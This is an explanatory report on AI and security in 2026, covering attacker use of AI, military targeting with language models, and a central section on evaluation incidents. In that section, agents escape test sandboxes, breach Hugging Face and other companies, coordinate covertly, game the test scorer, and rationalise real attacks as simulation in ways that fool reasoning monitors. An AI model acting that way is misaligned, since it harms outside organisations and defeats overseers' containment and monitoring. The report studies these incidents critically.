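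GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 methods, though several low-risk accounts had used more. It differed from them in how its agent framework linked the steps. Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of orchestration, so a defender who uses ATT&CK to classify an attack could miss its most dangerous feature.

The study is good evidence that AI lets inexperienced people attempt more kinds of attack, but weaker evidence that they succeed. It has no comparison group of hackers working without AI.

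### Attackers ignore most of the new flaws

If AI were making attackers much more capable, they should be exploiting more software flaws in real attacks. The most detailed figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 141 flaws between January and August 2026, more than the 127 they exploited in all of 2025. But over those eight months, the number of flaws researchers and companies disclosed each month doubled from 5,045 to 10,740. Google saw attackers use only 0.23% of the year's disclosures.

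The security firm VulnCheck has a higher figure, probably because it counts exploitation differently. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), the exploited share stayed near 1.4% while the total number of recorded flaws passed 100,000 by mid-November. Because that total has more than doubled, a steady share means that attackers are exploiting more than twice as many flaws.

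Google's figures also show a shift towards high-risk flaws. In 2025, attackers exploited 28 flaws that Google rates as high risk. In the first eight months of 2026, they exploited 75. That is about seven more a month, which accounts for the entire increase in the number of flaws exploited per month.

Zero-days rose more slowly, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to eleven a month in the first eight months of 2026. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) calls this increase marginal, which seems too dismissive. At eleven a month, 2026 would end with about 130 zero-days. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 in 2025 and a record 100 in 2023.

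Google thinks most of the growth comes from flaws that already have a fix. It says attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse the fix than to look for new flaws, but the figures can't confirm this. Disclosures were already rising quickly before AI agents were any good at hacking. Greig (2026), in *Google*, cites a 263% increase in annual submissions to the US government's vulnerability database between 2020 and 2025. Public records also have no standard label for flaws that AI found.

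The PHP flaws of October 2026 give some reason to doubt the more alarming forecasts. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, and security researchers had found two critical flaws in it after audits with OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Most of the exploits didn't work. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. Attackers had plenty of AI-written code and a target on most of the web, but that wasn't enough, at least in the first five days. Quick patching may explain this as much as bad exploits do.

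### Faster attacks or stronger attackers?

One reading of this evidence is that AI mainly makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper. Google's counts fit this reading, and so do the known campaigns, most of which relied on published flaws, stolen passwords and existing tools. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at about 100, for roughly $5,000 in AI fees, or about $50 per successful break-in.

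The opposing view is that AI gives small groups abilities that only states used to have. The best evidence for it is in the discovery of zero-days, which has traditionally required rare skills or a lot of money. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. Google inferred AI's role from the style of the code, which included a made-up severity score. The exploit was fairly modest because it required a valid password, and Google may have prevented its use by finding it first. Irregular's results are more worrying on this point than any real attack seen so far.

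However, the best state hackers have more than zero-days. They can also get into well-defended networks and stay there unnoticed, and the public tests give little reason to think that a model can do this alone. AISI's ranges don't test it, and GPT-6 Astra scored barely higher on evasion than its predecessor. States are also using AI. Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits, building a collection that would have been impractical to manage by hand. Cybersecurity Dive quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, as saying that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". Criminals could therefore become much more capable without catching up with states.

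For now the first reading fits the evidence better, but it understates the effect of speed and low cost. Breaking into hundreds of organisations at once used to take a large staff. A small group can now do it with agents, even if each break-in is ordinary. In that limited sense, AI does give small groups a capability that only states and big criminal organisations had. The case for the stronger reading may also improve quickly. GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's challenges as its predecessor, and open-weight models have been only months behind the best closed ones.

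### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

Defenders can use the same abilities, and some have gained a great deal. Google's own AI tools helped it fix 1,072 security bugs in the two versions of Chrome it released in June 2026, more than in the previous 23 versions over two years, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026). Google also estimates that it saves hundreds of hours a month by automating much of the work of sorting bug reports and passing them to the right programmer.

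Google is unusually well placed to benefit because it employs the people who fix Chrome and can send updates straight to users. Elsewhere, AI finds flaws much faster than people fix them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its models. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, which means about one in 23 had a fix.

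Publishing a flaw also helps attackers, as the PaperCut and exploit_agent cases showed. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Markovic reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within a week. AI also tends to find the kind of flaw that attackers want. Half of the flaws that Google credits AI with finding let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws, though this is probably because researchers use their agents on sensitive software.

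AI products have become targets too. Researchers and companies disclosed more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, half of them in agent frameworks. Companies that install agents to strengthen their defences may therefore be giving attackers another way in.

Opinion is similarly divided on open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that they could lead to widespread and devastating attacks, while others think they help defenders more. In July 2026, an agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and a closed model's safeguards led it to refuse to help with the defence. Forlini reports that the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. One case can't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, but it shows that restrictions on a model can also hinder defenders.

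An organisation that installs updates within a day gets most of the benefit of using AI to find software flaws, but a school that waits until the end of term may be worse off than before. This is because its software now has more published flaws, and the PaperCut attacker needed less than four hours to turn one into a break-in.

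## Have AI agents broken into systems without being told to?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had not asked them to attack anyone outside the test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had also broken into real systems during tests. Nobody involved had a harmful purpose, so these were not cases of misuse.

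### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, including material for testing AI. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into its servers, but it did not know whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack.

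OpenAI published its own account, *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in August. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must write an exploit for a particular software flaw. They worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

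Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on these 198 looked for other ways to pass. They discovered that they could leave notes for each other in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent coordinated others by sending them hundreds of assignments.

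On 8 July agents exploited a flaw in the package store to reach the internet. They found Hugging Face users' credentials that had leaked online, then used weaknesses in the company's systems to get further in. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. About 700 agents took part.

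OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to generate the secret codes that would prove success, but they expected the scorer to read their records and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

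According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials. The agents also copied some users' private data, and The Decoder reports that they compromised credentials on four other platforms.

### Two months of warnings

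OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents taking ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

A week later the agents' activity knocked the package store offline, and staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

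When Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to connect the break-in to the company's own agents the next day, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had failed to act on several warnings.

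OpenAI has since shut down the research model and restricted what its test environments can reach. It is extending automated monitoring of agents' actions and written reasoning to training and testing. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when the alarm went off but the test continued. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

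### Four more incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins. In August, the company found a fourth in records its first search had missed. In September, Anthropic covered all four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. By then, a scan of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious.

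All four happened in tests built by Irregular, the company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra. Claude was told to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

| Model | How it came to attack outsiders | What happened |
|---|---|---|
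| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It was unable to abort its task | It broke into third parties' systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had a name like the fictional target's | It took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software | Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and it got into a security company's database |
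| Internal research model | It could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others | It broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, so it went unnoticed for about seven months. The earliest of the other three was in April. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in July, the two it could reach had not detected anything. The PyPI package probably did limited harm, because PyPI removed it within about an hour and Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them.

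Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem. It has since added live monitors that can block an agent's actions and made its test environments more secure. It has also set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards, and it tests new models for the behaviour seen in these incidents.

### A leaky test or a reckless model?

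In July Anthropic blamed the test set-up more than the model, calling its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took a similar view of both companies' cases, arguing in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the Hugging Face breach was mainly a containment problem. This view has considerable merit, because Anthropic's models could not have attacked anyone if their tests had been offline as intended, and Opus 4.7 was much less likely to go ahead when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

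By September Anthropic had changed its mind, mostly because of Mythos 5. The model needed an account to publish its package, and the account required an email address. It looked for a phone number to register an email address, and for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Early on, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then decided it was probably in a simulation.

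Anthropic tested that explanation in two ways. First, researchers showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time and without the surrounding story. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly said so about only 1%. Second, the researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11% without the added evidence, but it still acted outside the test about 45% of the time either way. The planned upload stopped only when the researchers inserted an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet.

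These replays started partway through a run, so the model may partly have been continuing what it had already begun. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when given right before the next action, but only 40% when given three turns earlier. Even so, the experiments are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model went ahead only because it had been misinformed.

The OpenAI case is clearer. Its agents' task was to break out of their environment using only one specific flaw. METR found that the agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside this task. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% quickly joined in anyway. OpenAI thinks training encouraged this. One agent, for example, had earned a reward by breaking into the system that held a reference answer and copying the answer. This kind of cheating became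 more common as training went on.

AISI's incident helps to separate the model's role from the environment's, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, with no known harm. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, which is a fault in the test. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs. If both counts cover the same tests, only one of the other 79 runs went wrong. So the choice of model seems to have mattered a great deal, although some of the other models may just have been worse at hacking.

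OpenAI's records describe two agents that turned to hacking during training without being asked to. In May, an agent whose job was to complete a spreadsheet tried to break into the package store because it could not open the files it needed. Another, which had to set the time on a social media post, gave itself full control of its machine when the page offered no way to set it. Some analysts think the idea of agents acting on their own is overstated. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* argues that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agents would have hacked anyone without prompting. The tests did tell the agents to hack something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The two training cases give some reason to doubt this view, though they don't show how often an agent would do the same for a customer.

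Poor monitoring better explains why the incidents lasted so long than why they began, and better monitoring may still miss some incidents. Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's written reasoning after the event for sabotage and recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted that reasoning. The live monitors that block actions reliably caught the behaviour.

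### What outsiders have checked

Hugging Face detected the attack, announced it and went to the FBI before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. This is hard to reconcile with the suspicion among some commentators, reported by Pinsent Masons, of a publicity stunt.

METR's investigation independently supports the main story. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board. But OpenAI set the period under review and could remove non-public information from the report. METR did not assess the company's safeguards or its response, so the only outside check on the decision to let the June test continue came from advisers OpenAI hired. Because there was too much material for people to read, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and could not rule out that the model had given a misleading picture.

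The detailed analysis of Anthropic's four incidents comes from the company itself, although it has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine. In September, it signed an agreement for METR to investigate, initially for eight weeks. Abdullahi (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, that METR's researchers were getting the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's employees. METR also runs its own tests, and said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of its agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

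### No malicious user to catch

Rules against misuse are designed to identify people with bad intentions, for example by checking customers or closing suspicious accounts. They would not have prevented any of these break-ins, because the people running the tests were authorised to do so and were trying to make the models safer. The testers also had a legitimate reason for turning off the filters that might have blocked the attacks.

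Oversight of such agents has to start with what they can reach. Anthropic's cases show that someone should check whether a supposedly offline test really is offline. OpenAI's case shows that one barrier is not enough, because its agents found flaws in the barrier that nobody knew about. Tighter limits can make a test less informative, since agents need software and realistic surroundings to show what they can do. That makes it more important to monitor tests live and to give someone both the authority and a clear duty to stop them when necessary.

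The case for a legal duty to report is based on how these incidents came to light. OpenAI made the connection after its victim had reported the break-in publicly, and Anthropic looked for incidents of its own because OpenAI had disclosed its case. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into learned of it only because Anthropic told them. When reporting is voluntary, the companies that search hardest have the most incidents to disclose. METR admits that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of its decisions about the report. A legal duty would cover less candid companies too, but it would achieve little unless companies also had to keep records of their tests and review them.

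## How are armed forces using language models to direct drones and choose targets?

Armed forces want language models for two jobs. The first is to turn a commander's words into instructions that drones can follow, which is still mostly at the trial stage. The second is to help find and rank targets. The United States reportedly used a language model for this in its 2026 war against Iran.

### One operator, many drones

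Most military drones need at least one trained operator each. Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its front-line units in 2025, and those units fly them one at a time. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* points out that US commanders can't spare that many troops. The Pentagon's Replicator programme tried to buy thousands of small autonomous drones quickly and missed its delivery goal, but meeting it would not have settled who would fly them. Earlier US trials of drone groups used simple or choreographed manoeuvres.

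On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that would let one person command a mixed fleet of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. The software must turn a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic input into machine execution" (haptic means by touch), according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). The unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, set up the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to Replicator.

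The software had to work with vehicles from any maker. Companies had 12 days to apply, and any company that failed a round of tests was eliminated. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes the contest's five phases over six months, from software development to real-world tests. The later phases include finding targets and eventually engaging them.

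A language model suits the first part of the job, turning a plain-language order into a structured instruction that other software can carry out. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the warfare group, wanted operators to describe the effect, limits, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus or programming each behaviour. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* describes voice as likely to be the hardest part, because AI handles speech less well than text. But typing is a poor alternative for soldiers in combat, who want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings.

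The orchestrator also has to plan for several kinds of drone and revise the plan without asking for new orders. Because jamming may cut the connection, the guidance for companies required the software to handle interrupted links and show operators how much contact they really had, "preventing false assumptions of control". Donovan also wanted the human, "the ethical decision maker", always to understand what the system is doing and why. These demands conflict to some extent, since operators can't get updates from a drone that has lost contact.

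### Who joined and who left

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two defence technology firms in the contest, one of which The Decoder names as Applied Intuition. Two people familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting.

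Elon Musk's SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were reportedly working together on the entire project. In 2015, Musk signed an open letter warning about autonomous weapons.

Google advanced in a Pentagon drone swarm contest but told the government on 11 February that it would not continue. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

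Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The proposal doesn't necessarily contradict the company's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons, since a person gives an orchestrated swarm its orders, but that depends on how much the proposal left to the software afterward.

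According to The Decoder, several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should translate commands but not control how the drones behave.

The contest was planned to last six months but had still not finished by 19 November, when the Pentagon announced progress on the programme without naming any winners. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the results will become public when the contest ends. Until then, outsiders can't judge how often the software misunderstands an order, which is probably the most important thing to know about it.

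A related US experiment, Swarm Forge, shows how easily descriptions of such systems can obscure whether a person or the AI chooses the targets. On 8 January, a lead drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the lead drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Auterion's account would make the swarm semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, but the narrator's description could also fit an autonomous weapon.

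### How an order can go wrong

One sample order in the contest guidance tells vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait for further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order doesn't define a threat or specify what the vehicles should do if one crosses. Soldiers would probably know both from their briefing, but someone would have to supply this information to software in a form it can use.

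Suppose a commander is guarding a river with four small aircraft and two uncrewed boats, some of them armed. The commander says, "Two aircraft to the crossing. If anything comes over, stop it. Boats hold."

Speech recognition first turns the sound into text. Noise from a nearby engine might cause it to transcribe "boats hold" as "both hold". The two aircraft might then stay where they are, leaving the crossing unwatched.

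The language model then has to fill in an instruction that specifies the vehicles, place, task, conditions and limits. The commander has left much of this open. "The crossing" could be the road bridge or the ford two kilometres downstream. "Anything" includes an ambulance. "Stop it" could mean blocking the road, warning the driver or shooting. "Hold" could mean that the boats must stay put or only that they must hold their fire, leaving them free to move. Unless the model prompts the commander to clarify, it has to guess, and the guess may look just as definite in the finished instruction as the commander's own words.

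The model can also get a clear order wrong. If it leaves out the condition "if anything comes over", the aircraft may act against the first vehicle they see near the bridge, even one driving away from it.

Conventional software then selects the aircraft and plans their routes. It works from the instruction, not the original sentence, so it carries out a mistaken instruction just as it would a correct one. The commander may notice that the aircraft are heading for the ford and can then call them back, unless jamming has cut the link.

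Designers could prevent many of these errors by having the orchestrator restate the order before acting on it, for example, "Aircraft one and two will watch the road bridge, report anything that crosses and not fire." They could also require separate approval for any use of a weapon, however the commander words the order. Both precautions would add delay, and saving time is one of the main reasons for building an orchestrator.

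Restricting a language model to translating a commander's orders into drone commands limits its role, but the model may still settle which bridge the commander meant and what "stop" means. A bad translation is usually recoverable if the available commands cover only movement and filming, but it can determine who gets hurt if they include attack.

Drones can cause physical accidents without using a weapon. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* mentions a US Navy test in which a rogue drone caused a tugboat to capsize. The article's greater concern is combining the two military uses of AI. In its hypothetical example, a partly made-up intelligence assessment leads to a target recommendation, which a person approves within seconds and a drone swarm then carries out. Translating the order perfectly would not help, because the mistake is in the intelligence behind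 it.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone footage. The current version, the Maven Smart System, is made by the US company Palantir and covers much more of the kill chain. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) explains that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. It then classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. NATO has its own version, which the alliance's innovation accelerator, NATO DIANA, describes as modernising its operations command.

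Maven is a decision-support system, so a person is supposed to approve what it proposes. A language model is only a small part of it. Computer vision recognises vehicles in satellite images, and conventional software does most of the work of combining data from different sensors. A language model is useful for tasks that involve text, such as summarising the information in reports about a site and drafting the documents that go with a strike.

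The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven during the campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Their account makes Maven's use one of the better-established facts about AI in the war.

Generative AI's role is less certain. Livingstone reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and to draft legal justifications for the strikes. The New York Times' sources described a smaller role for Claude, which Futurism quotes as helping to "identify points of interest for military intelligence officers". Both accounts could be true, but they imply different degrees of influence. Claude would have more influence if it ranked targets, because a ranking already contains a judgement about what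 matters most, while a list of places leaves the choice to an officer. A ready-made legal justification could also make that judgement easier to accept.

The Washington Post reported that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours and that the United States hit more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate is little guide to how long or how carefully anyone checked a particular target, because many teams can work at once and planners had presumably prepared some targets before the war.

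### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and other counts range from about 150 to 180. Most of the dead were children.

The US military has investigated the strike. More than 120 days after the strike, the Trump administration had neither formally released the findings nor directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, so nearly everything known about the inquiry comes from people who spoke to journalists, usually anonymously.

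Their accounts agree most closely on the basic error. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have led to the mistake. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that old data may have been the cause. The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), confirmed the initial finding of US responsibility with two sources of its own and described a probable intelligence error. Futurism, citing the Times' sources, reports that officers at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

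In July three people told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is true, people had a chance to prevent the strike regardless of how good the AI was.

Evidence about AI's role came later and is weaker. In March, investigators were still looking into whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, although officials told the Times that the bombing was "human error" either way. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review as saying that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed this in a partisan newsletter. Its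 headline goes well beyond the finding, since AI was one of four factors and the Pentagon has published no conclusion.

Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This is the most direct claim about the software, but without the inquiry's records, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven found the site independently or passed on an old database entry.

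The evidence against Claude in particular is weaker still. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role in selecting the target, contrary to widespread early reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* says only that the campaign's targeting process used Maven, which was "reportedly integrated" with Claude. Even if it was, Claude may not have contributed to this particular strike.

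The explanation that best fits these accounts is that someone failed to update a record, and the targeting process treated the school as a military site. That could happen without a model generating any false information. AI may have made the error more dangerous by moving the target through the process quickly and by replacing work in which an analyst might have noticed the school. But the same record could have misled human planners, so the available evidence doesn't show that avoiding AI would have prevented the strike.

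David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, people could still have relied on the software too much, as Bloomberg reported.

Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI, this time to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software that compares every listed target with recent images could catch this kind of mistake, and it doesn't get tired. It would not help much if it relied on the same outdated data, or if officers took the lack of a warning as proof that a target was valid.

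### What Congress heard

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in the Army Times article *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses doubted whether human approval was enough to ensure control. They argued that people have less time to intervene as AI identifies and recommends more of the targets. They were concerned about decision-support systems as well as weapons that select targets themselves.

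The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir. The hearing is therefore good evidence of what informed critics fear, but it could not establish how long officers spent on each target in Iran or how often they rejected one.

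Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) urges states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI of any kind, including generative AI, until rules are in place. It also calls on armed forces to disclose what part AI plays in their use of force. Disclosure would be useful even to people who oppose halting AI targeting. Tech Policy Press reports that when the Pentagon was asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that had reportedly used AI and killed civilians, it said it could not determine whether AI had been involved. Unless armed forces record what a system recommended and how people responded, even an honest inquiry may be unable to answer that question.

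### Ukraine's drones rely on vision, not language

Livingstone interviewed a Ukrainian drone developer who saw Minab as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison is reasonable as far as human judgement is concerned, but the technology is different. The autonomy already common on Ukrainian attack drones mostly comes from small computer-vision models that run on the drone and are unrelated to chatbots.

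Ukrainian developers turned to onboard vision largely because of jamming. A drone often loses the radio link to its pilot as it approaches its target, so the software has to finish the flight by following the object the pilot picked in the camera image. Some systems can also recognise types of vehicle and suggest them to the pilot.

A vision model of this kind has one narrow task, so it can be small enough to run on a cheap, light computer without an internet connection. The most capable language models need far more computing power than a small expendable drone can carry. The vision model can't interpret orders or plan missions. It can still make a lethal mistake, such as misidentifying a tractor as an armoured vehicle, but better language skills would not prevent that.

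| | Drone orchestrator | Maven | Typical Ukrainian attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A spoken or written order | Images, signals, reports | The drone's camera image |
| What comes out | Instructions for several vehicles | Proposed targets and weapons | Flight towards a chosen object |
| Part for a language model | Interpreting the order | Reportedly ranking targets and drafting text | Usually none |
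| Characteristic mistake | Misreading what the commander meant | Recommending a site on old or false information | Following the wrong object |

A future drone force could combine all three. According to the contest guidance, the orchestrator may eventually have to run without cloud access, which would bring language models closer to the front. For now, footage of a Ukrainian drone homing in on a tank shows what machine vision can do in combat rather than what a language model can do.

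### China and Russia

China's armed forces are interested in both uses of language models, but the public evidence consists mostly of research and prototypes. Researchers with links to the Chinese military adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the US company Meta, to answer military questions. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a support vehicle that used DeepSeek models. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based planning system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners, but the speed of the assessments does not indicate their quality. These examples show what Chinese institutions want to build, but none shows a language model directing drones or choosing targets in a real operation.

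The clearest evidence of Russia using AI in drones concerns computer vision. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that carries a small computer to search for targets on its own. Ukraine has an interest in emphasising the threat, but it also has captured wreckage to examine. If the description is right, the V2U is more autonomous than a drone that follows an object its pilot has chosen, and it does not need a language model.

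## Has commercial AI been used to write software for autonomous weapons?

Russia's armed forces have engineers and factories to build drones like the V2U, but in May 2026 a small team in Russia set out to build a swarm of drones that would choose and attack targets by themselves. The team wrote the core of the software with Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic sells to the public.

Anthropic describes the project in its September 2026 threat report, which is also the source of the GTG-20006 and ShinyHunters hacking cases. The report is the company's first to treat software for conventional weapons as a category of misuse. It covers six weapons-related cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, people used Claude to design weapons or write weapons software. In the other two, they used it to buy goods for Russian government and defence customers and to collect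 information on foreign weapons. Only the drone swarm would clearly have been an autonomous weapon, and no weapon in the six cases is known to have worked.

### A swarm meant to choose its own targets

Anthropic labels the Russian project GTG-27005, while the team called it "DronDoc" or "Serafim". The team was working on cheap first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally steers into a target through the drone's camera, and wanted them to fly without a pilot. The software had to let the drones share information, keep them coordinated when something failed, steer each one into its target and give the command to detonate. The team also wanted it to locate enemy drone pilots.

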